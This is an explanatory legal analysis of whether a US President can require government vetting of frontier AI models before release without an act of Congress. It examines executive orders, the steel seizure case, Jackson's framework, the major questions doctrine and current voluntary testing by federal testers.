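# Can the US President Require AI Models to Be Vetted Before Release Without an Act of Congress?

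## What would it mean to require vetting of AI models?

In pre-deployment vetting, a government examines an AI model before the developer releases it. The US debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and already let federal testers examine some of them by agreement. In 2026 it became a practical question whether the President could require such testing under the executive branch's existing authority, or whether Congress would have to pass a law first.

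The main argument for vetting AI models before release is that it would give people more time to prepare their defenses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws in software, and the announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person about 20 hours. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites that result and points out that developers know what a new model can do weeks or months before the small businesses, nonprofits and local governments that would have to defend themselves against it.

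### Statutes, orders, rules and agreements

Washington has four instruments for getting a model tested, and they differ in who makes them and whom they bind.

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress passes over the President's veto. It binds everyone it covers, including companies, if it is consistent with the Constitution, and it normally lasts until Congress changes it. Members of Congress have proposed statutes on AI testing. One bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, but it was still a proposal in July 2026, when it appeared in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

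An executive order is a written directive from the President to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them, but it is generally accepted that Presidents may. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an overview for the research staff of Congress, cites as one of the first George Washington's request that the heads of departments send him a clear account of their affairs. Washington was instructing his own subordinates. An order can bind a private company, which is not the President's subordinate, only if the President's authority comes from the Constitution itself or from an act of Congress. Richards treats this as settled law.

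In the best-known example, from 1952, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills so that a strike would not halt production during the Korean War. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized it. President Trump also intervened in private plants in April 2020, with an order that aimed to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Unlike Truman, he could point to a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct and survey industry for national defense, whether or not his order would have survived a lawsuit.

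Issuing the requirement as a proclamation or memorandum instead of an executive order would not change its legal force. Justice Department lawyers have concluded that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title.

The President can issue an executive order quickly, without waiting for Congress or an agency's procedures, but orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors tell their employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009. A developer planning a model two years ahead could not count on a vetting order outlasting the President who signed it.

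An agency such as the Commerce Department can issue rules, also called regulations, that bind private companies as fully as a statute can. But the agency can do this only if Congress has given it the power, which Congress grants to carry out a particular statutory program, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. For most binding rules, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) also requires the agency to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before the rule takes effect, which usually takes months or years.

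Presidents often combine the two, ordering an agency to write a rule or issue a demand under a statute that the agency administers. The President's order does not expand the agency's power under that statute. If Congress never gave the Commerce Department power to delay the release of software, the President cannot authorize the department to do so unless the Constitution gives the President that power directly.

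A voluntary agreement avoids the problem because the company consents, but the government has no legal penalty for a developer that declines to sign. The review that Trump set up in June 2026 works this way. According to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a developer that opts out faces commercial and reputational consequences but no legal ones. The article adds that even a "voluntary" review may carry weight when the federal government is such a large customer.

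### Five duties, from notice to approval

People use "mandatory vetting" to mean different things. A vetting rule might place any of five duties on a developer, listed here from lightest to heaviest, each with an example.

1. Notify the government: a company tells the Commerce Department that it plans to release a new model in the spring.
2. Report its own test results: a company sends in what its staff found when they tried to get the model to help with a cyberattack.
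3. Give access for testing: a company lets government evaluators run the unreleased model and see whether it can break into a simulated network.
4. Wait a set period: a company holds back a finished model for 30 days, whatever the testers find.
5. Obtain approval: a company may not release the model until an agency clears it.

A rule could combine several of these duties, and the heavier ones do not always include the lighter ones. For instance, a company could wait 30 days before release without giving anyone outside the company access to the model.

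Actual proposals have covered most of this list. President Biden's October 2023 order relied on the DPA to impose testing and reporting requirements, as researchers at the Mercatus Center point out. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described something much closer to approval. He told Fox Business that future models should be released only after they have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* notes that the May draft of Trump's order already ruled out an approval requirement, and that the signed version kept this wording.

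The burden on the developer depends on the duty. Notice and reporting require it to share some information and use staff time. Giving outsiders access to the model is a greater burden, because the model is often the most valuable thing the company owns. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details stored in federal systems could attract attackers. A waiting period delays the developer in a race with competitors, so its length matters a good deal. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days for review, compared with 30 in the final order. An approval requirement takes the release decision away from the company, possibly with no deadline.

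A law may support the lighter duties but not the heavier ones. Congress often lets agencies collect information from industry. It less often lets them forbid a product until an official approves it, and when it does, it usually names the kind of product, as it did with drugs. One part of the DPA, for example, lets the government obtain information from firms, which Ball and Frazier describe as a power to take testimony and to inspect books, records and properties. A demand for existing test results seems close to that power. A demand for the model itself fits less well, and it is hard to see how a power to inspect records would let an official stop a release. Ball and Frazier doubt that this part of the act suits the governance of frontier models at all. Export controls do involve a form of approval, because they work through licenses, but the licenses are for exports, and a company releasing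 a model to American customers may not be exporting anything.

Whether the President can require vetting depends on which of the five duties each law covers, and for which models, so there is unlikely to be a single yes-or-no answer.

### What federal testers do now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it.

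CAISI's testing depends on agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

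The evaluators look for capabilities that bear on national security. For cyberattacks, they would want to know whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and string such steps together with little human help. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and after release, and experts from other agencies may take part.

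This arrangement has gaps. The Congressional Research Service observes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. Any voluntary scheme also covers less if a major developer stays away. Ball and Frazier are more hopeful that companies will take part, because they think none would want to be known as the one that skipped federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks.

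Compulsory vetting would also add to CAISI's funding problems. The center has about 30 staff and has received $30 million since 2024, according to figures from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, cited by Federal News Network. The institute calls the center "chronically underfunded" and wants Congress to give it $50 million to $100 million a year. A President can give CAISI more work by executive order, but cannot draw more money from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated. Even a President with clear legal power to compel testing would therefore depend on Congress to fund the testers. If the rules included a waiting period or an approval requirement, a shortage of testers could lead to shallow tests or late releases.

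### Events from 2023 to 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which invoked the DPA to require testing and reporting on AI models.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.
- April and May 2026: after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, the White House debated a review system for new models, and Trump called off a planned signing over concern that the order would slow American companies.
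- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and which invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the National Security Agency, for up to 30 days before wider release.
- June 12, 2026: the administration issued an export-control order against Anthropic's models, requiring the company to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.
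- August 3, 2026: the White House announced that the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was complete but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Ball and Frazier argue that no existing law gives the President a sound basis for requiring vetting, which would leave any mandate to Congress. Two administrations have acted on a broader view of their powers. One invoked the Defense Production Act to demand reports on AI models, and the other used export controls to make a developer withdraw a model.

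## Does the Constitution itself give the President this power?

If the President had inherent power to require vetting, meaning power that comes from the Constitution itself, no statute would be necessary. Ball and Frazier considered only statutes when they looked for a legal basis for mandatory vetting, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has rested a vetting rule on the Constitution alone. The likely reason is that, under the leading case, a general vetting rule for commercial models would be very hard to defend without Congress, although there is some room for a short emergency order.

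### The steel seizure case

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract, so President Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. The union accepted the board's proposal, the companies rejected it, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and the Secretary of Defense swore that 84% of the national output of certain alloy steel went into military goods. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on and run them for the United States.

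Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and later wrote that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action. The companies sued, and on June 2, less than eight weeks after the order, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6 to 3.

Congress had considered giving Presidents this power five years earlier and decided not to. While it was writing the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which deals with labor disputes, the House voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the President seize industries facing a shutdown. The act instead let the President ask a court to halt a dangerous strike for up to 80 days and then report to Congress. Other statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. It complained that the procedure in one of these statutes, the DPA, was "much too cumbersome, involved, and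 time-consuming" for the crisis.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that since no act of Congress authorized the seizure, the power had to come from the Constitution. The government pointed to the President's role as Commander in Chief, but the cases it cited concerned officers fighting in a theater of war, and Black thought that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers. The government also pointed to the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. In his view, that duty counted against Truman, because executing the laws does not include making them. He observed that the order, like a statute, gave reasons for a policy, laid down rules of conduct and let an official issue further rules.

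That description fits a vetting order better than it fits Truman's steel order, which dealt with one dispute and a list of named companies. A vetting order would set standing rules for every present and future developer of a frontier model and leave an agency to fill in the details.

Black's reasoning depended on who may make rules for private companies, not on how heavy the rules are, so it applies to vetting as well as seizure. Even to punish a company for failing to give notice, the lightest of the five duties, the government would need a law. The government could argue that vetting is much milder, since Truman took control of the mills, whereas a developer that must notify the Commerce Department of a new model still runs its own business. That difference is real and may affect how sympathetic a judge feels, but it doesn't remove the need for a law.

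### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with Black but wrote separately. He knew the other side of the argument well, because as Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General he had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls his concurrence the gold standard for analyzing executive power. The center is hardly neutral about Jackson, but the justices themselves were still quoting his opinion in 2026. It sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about the subject:

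1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The President's power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything the office holds in its own right plus everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President can rely only on the office's own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority or where it is unclear which of them has it.
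3. The action conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress. The President's power is then at its lowest, because it consists of the office's own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had passed three sets of rules on taking over private plants and property, and Truman had followed none of them.

A vetting order that rests on a suitable statute would belong in the first category, and a court would start from a strong presumption in its favor. But citing a statute does not by itself put an order in that category. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, raised this objection to Biden's 2023 order in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He pointed out that the order named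 the DPA in general terms but did not identify the provision that authorized its reporting duties. A court would look for that provision, and under the major questions doctrine it might require clear wording.

If the President required vetting without any statute, the order would probably fall into the twilight zone, because no statute now requires or forbids government testing of AI models before release. The President would not be in direct conflict with Congress, but would gain no additional power from its silence. Jackson expected such cases to depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on abstract theory, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

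A developer would argue that the order belongs in the third category. It could say that Congress has already written detailed statutes on defense production, exports and emergencies, each with its own conditions, and that a President who bypasses them is repeating Truman's mistake. The government would reply that the 1952 statutes dealt with taking over plants, which is what Truman did, while none of today's statutes deals with releasing software to Americans. The government seems to have the stronger argument for now, but making it means admitting that Congress never gave the President this power.

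### What do failed bills show?

Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills. Chilson cited a count of 78 active ones in March 2024 and argued that a President cannot regulate a subject that Congress has chosen to consider deliberately. One more recent proposal, the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026", would require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the consulting firm EY. If bills like this never pass, does their failure move a vetting order into Jackson's third category?

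A bill that dies in committee is weak evidence of what Congress wants. Members may have opposed it, run out of time, or preferred another version. The evidence was much stronger in the steel case, where the House held a recorded debate on seizure and rejected it, and Congress then enacted a different procedure for the same kind of emergency. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who also voted against Truman, treated that history as if Congress had written the refusal into the act.

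Congressional inaction can even help the President's side. Chief Justice Fred Vinson recalled in his *Youngstown* dissent that a senator proposed in 1941 to let the President seize plants where a stoppage would delay defense production. The proposal failed that session, and some opponents said it was unnecessary because the President already had the power.

The analysis would change if Congress voted down mandatory vetting, or passed a law that dealt with the same risk another way. For example, Congress might require audits by private firms and leave the release decision to the developer. A President who then demanded government approval would be in much the same position as Truman, who used a different procedure from the one Congress had provided.

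### The case for inherent power

The dissent in the steel case supplies most of the material for a defense of vetting without a statute. Put as an argument, it would run like this:

1. The President commands the armed forces and leads in foreign affairs, and foreign enemies could use a powerful AI model against the United States.
2. The President must see that the laws are faithfully executed, including those that protect federal computers and critical infrastructure.
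3. A new model can create a danger faster than Congress can pass a law.
4. Congress has long accepted that Presidents act first in such situations.
5. Therefore the President may require vetting, at least until Congress decides otherwise.

Each of the four premises is partly true, but the argument applies precedents about diplomacy, public property, federal officers or actual hostilities to a private company that wants to sell a product in the United States.

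#### War and foreign affairs

Lawyers who favor broad presidential power often start with *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Prosecutors had charged the company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, which was at war with Paraguay. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on such sales. It called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations and said this power does not depend on an act of Congress.

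But Congress had authorized Franklin Roosevelt to ban the sales, in a joint resolution of May 1934 that also set the criminal penalties, so the case belongs in Jackson's first category. The Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress had given him too much discretion. It upheld the ban because the resolution's whole aim was to affect a situation abroad, and expressly said that such freedom from statutory limits might not be acceptable in domestic affairs.

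The case still helps the government somewhat. The banned sales took place inside the United States, so a domestic transaction can be a matter of foreign affairs when the buyer is a foreign army. A developer that planned to sell a cyberattack model to a hostile state would be in a similar position. The government might go further and argue that any public release reaches foreign enemies through the internet. But that reasoning would put almost every product that foreigners can buy under the President's foreign-affairs power, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

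The President may still need a statute for a measure that affects foreign relations, as the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows. In that case, which struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, the government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, even though they plainly affect foreign relations. The comparison with AI vetting is limited, because tariffs are taxes and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone. Three of the justices also acknowledged that Presidents have some independent powers in foreign affairs.

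The Commander in Chief power has a similar limit. Jackson read it broadly when a President uses the armed forces against the outside world. But he denied that it also makes the President "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants", and he noted that the Constitution leaves raising and supplying the forces to Congress. The Court rejected the Commander in Chief argument even though the steel was going into ammunition for troops under fire, and a commercial AI model that no soldier is using has a weaker connection to the battlefield than that steel did.

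#### The duty to execute the laws

In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Court upheld the President's power to assign a federal officer to guard a justice traveling to hear cases, although no statute provided for a guard. Vinson relied on the case in his *Youngstown* dissent. He argued that the President's duty covers the whole "mass of legislation" Congress has passed, and that Presidents need flexibility in carrying it out. In Vinson's view, Truman was saving two programs Congress had enacted, one to buy military equipment and the other to hold down prices.

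A President could make the same argument about AI. Federal law makes it a crime to break into computers, and Congress has funded the defense of government networks. A model that can break into networks threatens both efforts, so by this reasoning the President may examine it before release.

*Neagle*, however, was about the President giving instructions to a federal officer, and it placed no new duty on a private business. Vinson had a closer precedent in *In re Debs* (1895), which grew out of the Pullman railroad strike and did involve private people. But in *Debs* the government obtained a court injunction to keep the mail and interstate commerce moving, rather than writing a rule for an industry and enforcing it by itself.

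A vetting requirement would also go beyond the laws it was supposed to execute, because it would forbid conduct that Congress has left lawful. A law against computer intrusion, for example, prohibits breaking into computers but does not require a software company to submit its product for testing. Frankfurter quoted an earlier justice, Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that the President's duty to execute the laws "does not go beyond the laws".

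#### Emergency

The argument for presidential power is most promising when it rests on an emergency, because the justices who ruled against Truman disagreed about what a crisis allows the President to do. Black, Jackson and William O. Douglas rejected the idea that a crisis gives him powers that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted. Tom Clark, who agreed only with the result, thought the President had extensive authority in a grave emergency unless Congress had already laid down a procedure for dealing with it. Harold Burton and Frankfurter joined Black's opinion, but Burton left open cases of imminent invasion or threatened attack, and Frankfurter left open a brief seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. The three dissenters would have upheld Truman's seizure.

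So only three of the nine justices in 1952 clearly ruled out an unwritten emergency power. That count does not bind today's Court, but a government lawyer would cite it.

Jackson gave the main reasons for refusing. He wrote that the framers knew about emergencies but provided no special powers for them, except to let the government suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) during rebellion or invasion. He warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and gave the example of Germany between the wars, where governments used a constitutional clause to suspend individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years. Three members of the Supreme Court repeated his warning in the 2026 tariff case. Jackson also thought the power unnecessary, because Congress can pass laws that take effect only when a President declares an emergency. In 1939 the Attorney General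 had listed 99 such grants of emergency or wartime power.

Vetting also fits badly with the idea of an emergency because developers release new frontier models several times a year, and a vetting rule would apply to all of them indefinitely. Chilson objected that Biden's order imposed "ongoing" duties and gave no sign of when the supposed emergency would end. He was writing about the DPA, but his objection is stronger against a President who has no statute at all. Congress has also had years of warning about AI, so it has had time to act, even if it was unwise not to.

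#### Acquiescence by Congress

Presidential practice can sometimes support a power that no text spells out. According to Frankfurter, Presidents must have followed the practice systematically and without a break for a long time, with the knowledge of Congress and without anyone questioning it.

Frankfurter's example was the withdrawal of public land from sale. Congress opened federal oil lands to private buyers in 1897, and by 1909 the head of the Geological Survey was reporting that the California fields would soon pass out of government hands (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *United States v. Midwest Oil Company*, 2013). President Taft withdrew land from sale, though no statute allowed him to. The Supreme Court upheld him in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915) because Presidents had long made such withdrawals. According to Frankfurter, they had made 252 over 80 years. The Court did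 not decide whether Taft would have had the power without that practice. The land also belonged to the United States, whereas an AI model belongs to its developer.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is a closer precedent for the government because it involved private rights. In return for the release of the American hostages Iran had held since 1979, the United States sent Iranian assets back to Iran and suspended Americans' legal claims against it. No statute expressly allowed the President to suspend the claims, but the Supreme Court upheld the suspension. It said a crucial factor was that Congress had implicitly approved a longstanding practice of settling such claims by agreement with foreign governments. The Court also drew support from related statutes, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate certain foreign-linked transactions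 in a declared emergency.

This is the best precedent for treating silence as consent, but it concerned a diplomatic settlement with a foreign state, and the official summary of the 2026 tariff decision calls it "exceedingly narrow". AI has no comparable history. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so they do not show that a President may punish a company for refusing. Biden's order did impose duties, but it cited a statute as its authority and lasted about 15 months.

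Events since June 2026 could become the start of such a practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has taken control over the release of powerful models without explicit authority from Congress. Even if that is right, his control has lasted only a few months and is contested. Frankfurter thought three plant seizures in 1941 were far too few to establish a power. But if Presidents keep controlling releases for many years and Congress never objects, a later court may find the argument more persuasive than it would today.

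### Three hard cases

Suppose the Defense Department hires a company to build a model for planning military operations. The President can order the department not to use the model until it passes a test, because deciding what equipment soldiers use is an ordinary part of commanding the military. That power does not extend to a version the company sells to hospitals, and it does not clearly let the President force an unwilling company to hand over a model. In 1948, Congress let the President take over plants that failed to fill certain military orders, which suggests that Congress did not think the command power was enough.

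The strongest case for inherent power would be an emergency in which intelligence agencies learn that a hostile group plans to attack the power grid next week, using a model that its developer will release in three days. Burton left open what the President could do about a threatened attack like this. In *United States v. Russell*, an 1872 case about the army's use of private steamboats, the Court accepted that officers may take private property in the face of "immediate and impending public danger". If the President ordered the developer to hold back this one model for a week and reported the order to Congress at once, the order might well survive in court. The government would have to prove the danger, and on Clark's view it would have to use any procedure that Congress had already provided.

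The British test results for Mythos Preview are good reason to worry about what somebody might do with the model, but they are not evidence that somebody is about to attack. If general capability counted as an emergency, every sufficiently advanced model would qualify, and the emergency exception would become a permanent licensing system.

An ordinary chatbot release is the easiest of the three cases because it involves no military customer and no particular attack to prevent. The government would have a weaker argument than Truman, who could point to a war and to a shutdown due within hours. Without a statute, neither a 30-day wait nor an approval requirement would have much chance, and a duty to report test results would lack a constitutional basis for the same reason.

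### Orders to the government's own staff

None of this prevents a President from organizing vetting inside the government. The June 2026 order mostly instructs agencies, including to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The President is telling federal employees how to do work that Congress has already given their agencies, which requires little further authority.

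Chilson made the same distinction in assessing Biden's order, although he disliked most of it. He counted 136 tasks for federal agencies, including reports, guidance documents and proposed rules, and accepted that the President could order many of them. He thought the order was strongest where it told the government to manage its own use of AI. His constitutional objection was to the section that required private companies to report on their models.

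One document can contain both kinds of instruction, and a court could strike down one and keep the other. A President can order CAISI to have a test ready for every new frontier model by the day its developer finishes training it. But if the developer refuses to hand over the model, the Constitution alone gives CAISI no general power to require it to.

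## How clearly must a statute authorize a vetting order?

If the Constitution alone does not support a vetting order, the President needs a statute. No statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, so government lawyers would have to rely on general language that Congress wrote for other purposes, often decades before such models existed. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected arguments of that kind when the executive branch claimed a large new power. It would probably also reject a rule that developers must obtain approval, but a demand for test results has a better chance of being upheld.

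### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance. It is not enough that the words of a statute could cover what the agency wants to do. Between August 2021 and June 2023 the government lost four cases of this type:

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the government claimed |
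|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases | a pause on evictions during the pandemic |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | a vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | a nationwide shift away from coal power |
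| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules | cancellation of $430 billion in student loans |

In all four cases, the justices in the majority doubted that Congress would delegate such large decisions in such vague words, even though the government's reading of the statute was at least possible. Closing coal plants does reduce emissions, and letting tenants stay in their homes may well slow the spread of a virus.

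Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over drugs and defined drugs to include anything, other than food, that is meant to change the body or how it works. Nicotine seems to fit that definition, but in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Court held that the FDA could not regulate tobacco, which the agency had said for years was outside its power. So even an agency with express power to approve one kind of product may not be able to extend that power to another.

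The Supreme Court addressed what makes a question major in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), a case about the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. As the Congressional Research Service (2022) summarizes the decision, courts should hesitate when there is something extraordinary about the "history and breadth" or the "economic and political significance" of the power an agency asserts. These are matters of degree, and the justices named no figure above which a question becomes major. *West Virginia v. EPA*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, criticizes the opinion for giving lower courts little guidance on this point. The cases suggest that the threshold is not very high. The stakes were nearly $50 billion in the eviction case and "billions of dollars in compliance costs" in the power plant case.

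There is more agreement on how to tell whether Congress has been clear. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in his dissent from the 2026 tariff decision, drew four considerations from the earlier cases, and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett had each listed much the same ones before:

1. Is the government using an old statute for a power that nobody would have expected when Congress passed it?
2. How has the executive branch read the statute in the past?
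3. Does the action fit the agency's usual work and expertise?
4. Does the power rest on a central provision, or on an obscure or cryptic one?

The government can win even when a statute's wording is general. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a statute that mentioned safety requirements for healthcare facilities but not vaccines. Federal officials had long told such facilities what precautions their staff must take. The workplace safety agency had no comparable history when it tried to impose a vaccination requirement on employers generally, and it lost.

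### The tariff case

*Learning Resources v. Trump* is the closest of these cases to a vetting order, because the President himself claimed the power and said he needed it to meet foreign threats. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. The tariffs covered goods from every trading partner, with some exemptions, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. He relied on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 others. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

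All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The government could not point to any other statute in which "regulate" covers taxation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate trading in securities but may not tax it. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the rate or duration or requires an investigation first.

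Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the six as sharply fractured over whether they also needed the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on it. He noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century, and that the government expected the tariffs to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. He also refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, pointing out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis.

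Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. She counted nine verbs and 11 kinds of transaction in the provision, which combine into 99 possible powers. None of the other 98 involves raising revenue, so it would be odd if "regulate importation" did.

Even the three justices who applied the doctrine do not agree on what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, and he wants a statute to delegate power in specific words. Barrett treats it as common sense about how to read instructions. In *Biden v. Nebraska* she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. A babysitter who takes them to an amusement park for two days has probably gone too far, even if they have fun. In Barrett's view, clues less obvious than express words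 can show that Congress meant to delegate a power. She might therefore vote to uphold a vetting order that has good support in a statute's context but no express language, while Gorsuch might vote against it.

Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, gave two reasons for upholding the tariffs. First, he thought the authorization was clear. President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, his lawyers had defended it under the same two words in an earlier statute, and an appeals court had accepted that defense before Congress used the words again in IEEPA. Second, he argued that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs, where Congress often writes broadly to give the President discretion.

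One of his examples was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). The Court allowed the military to detain an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban, under a law that authorized "necessary and appropriate force" but did not mention detention. Gorsuch answered that detaining enemy fighters is a normal part of war, over which the President has his own powers as Commander in Chief. He would relax the doctrine only where a statute overlaps with such powers, and the government had admitted that the President has none over peacetime tariffs.

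### Deference and delegation

Courts also no longer have to defer to agencies in ordinary cases. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), a court that found a statute unclear would accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department claimed that a statute about "products" lets it hold back AI models, a judge would hear the argument but would not have to accept it merely because it was reasonable.

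The change may matter less than it seems. The Daily Signal reports legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's view that courts can still defer to an agency when it applies the law to particular facts. In a vetting case, a judge would decide whether the statute covers AI models, but would probably give a good deal of weight to the government's testers on technical questions, such as whether a particular model can break into a corporate network.

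Even a clear statute must satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its lawmaking power. Congress must therefore supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses the authority it grants. The major questions doctrine addresses a separate issue, which is whether Congress has granted the authority at all.

Courts rarely strike down a statute under the nondelegation limit. Since 1935, the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for giving the executive branch too much discretion, and it again declined to do so in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The challengers objected to a system in which the commission collects contributions to pay for affordable communication services across the country, but the Court upheld it 6 to 3. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the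 Court found that Congress had given the commission sufficient guidance, and that the commission made every decision itself and used a private company only for advice.

A vetting statute could meet this standard fairly easily if Congress said which models it covers and what dangers testers should look for. But the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the case's three main opinions all emphasized that the larger the power, the less discretion Congress may leave open. A law that let an official ban any AI model for any reason would be at some risk of failing the standard, while one that required companies to file their test results would need far less guidance from Congress.

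Kavanaugh wrote a concurrence in *Consumers' Research*. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, he thought that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine had already eased many of the worries about broad grants of power. He also argued, as he later would in the tariff case, that the major questions doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends in national security or foreign policy.

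### Is AI vetting a major question?

The government would argue that a vetting order is not a major question, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and several of them already let CAISI test their work. It would add that a test before release does not reorganize an industry, as the Clean Power Plan might have done, or affect 84 million people, as OSHA's vaccine mandate would have.

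That describes a reporting duty fairly, but it is much less accurate for an approval requirement. An official who can refuse approval decides which general-purpose models Americans may use, and every business that builds products on those models has to wait for the decision. The number of people and businesses that depend on the developers matters more than the number of developers. No federal agency has ever had a general power to approve software before its release, so a court would also find the claim historically extraordinary.

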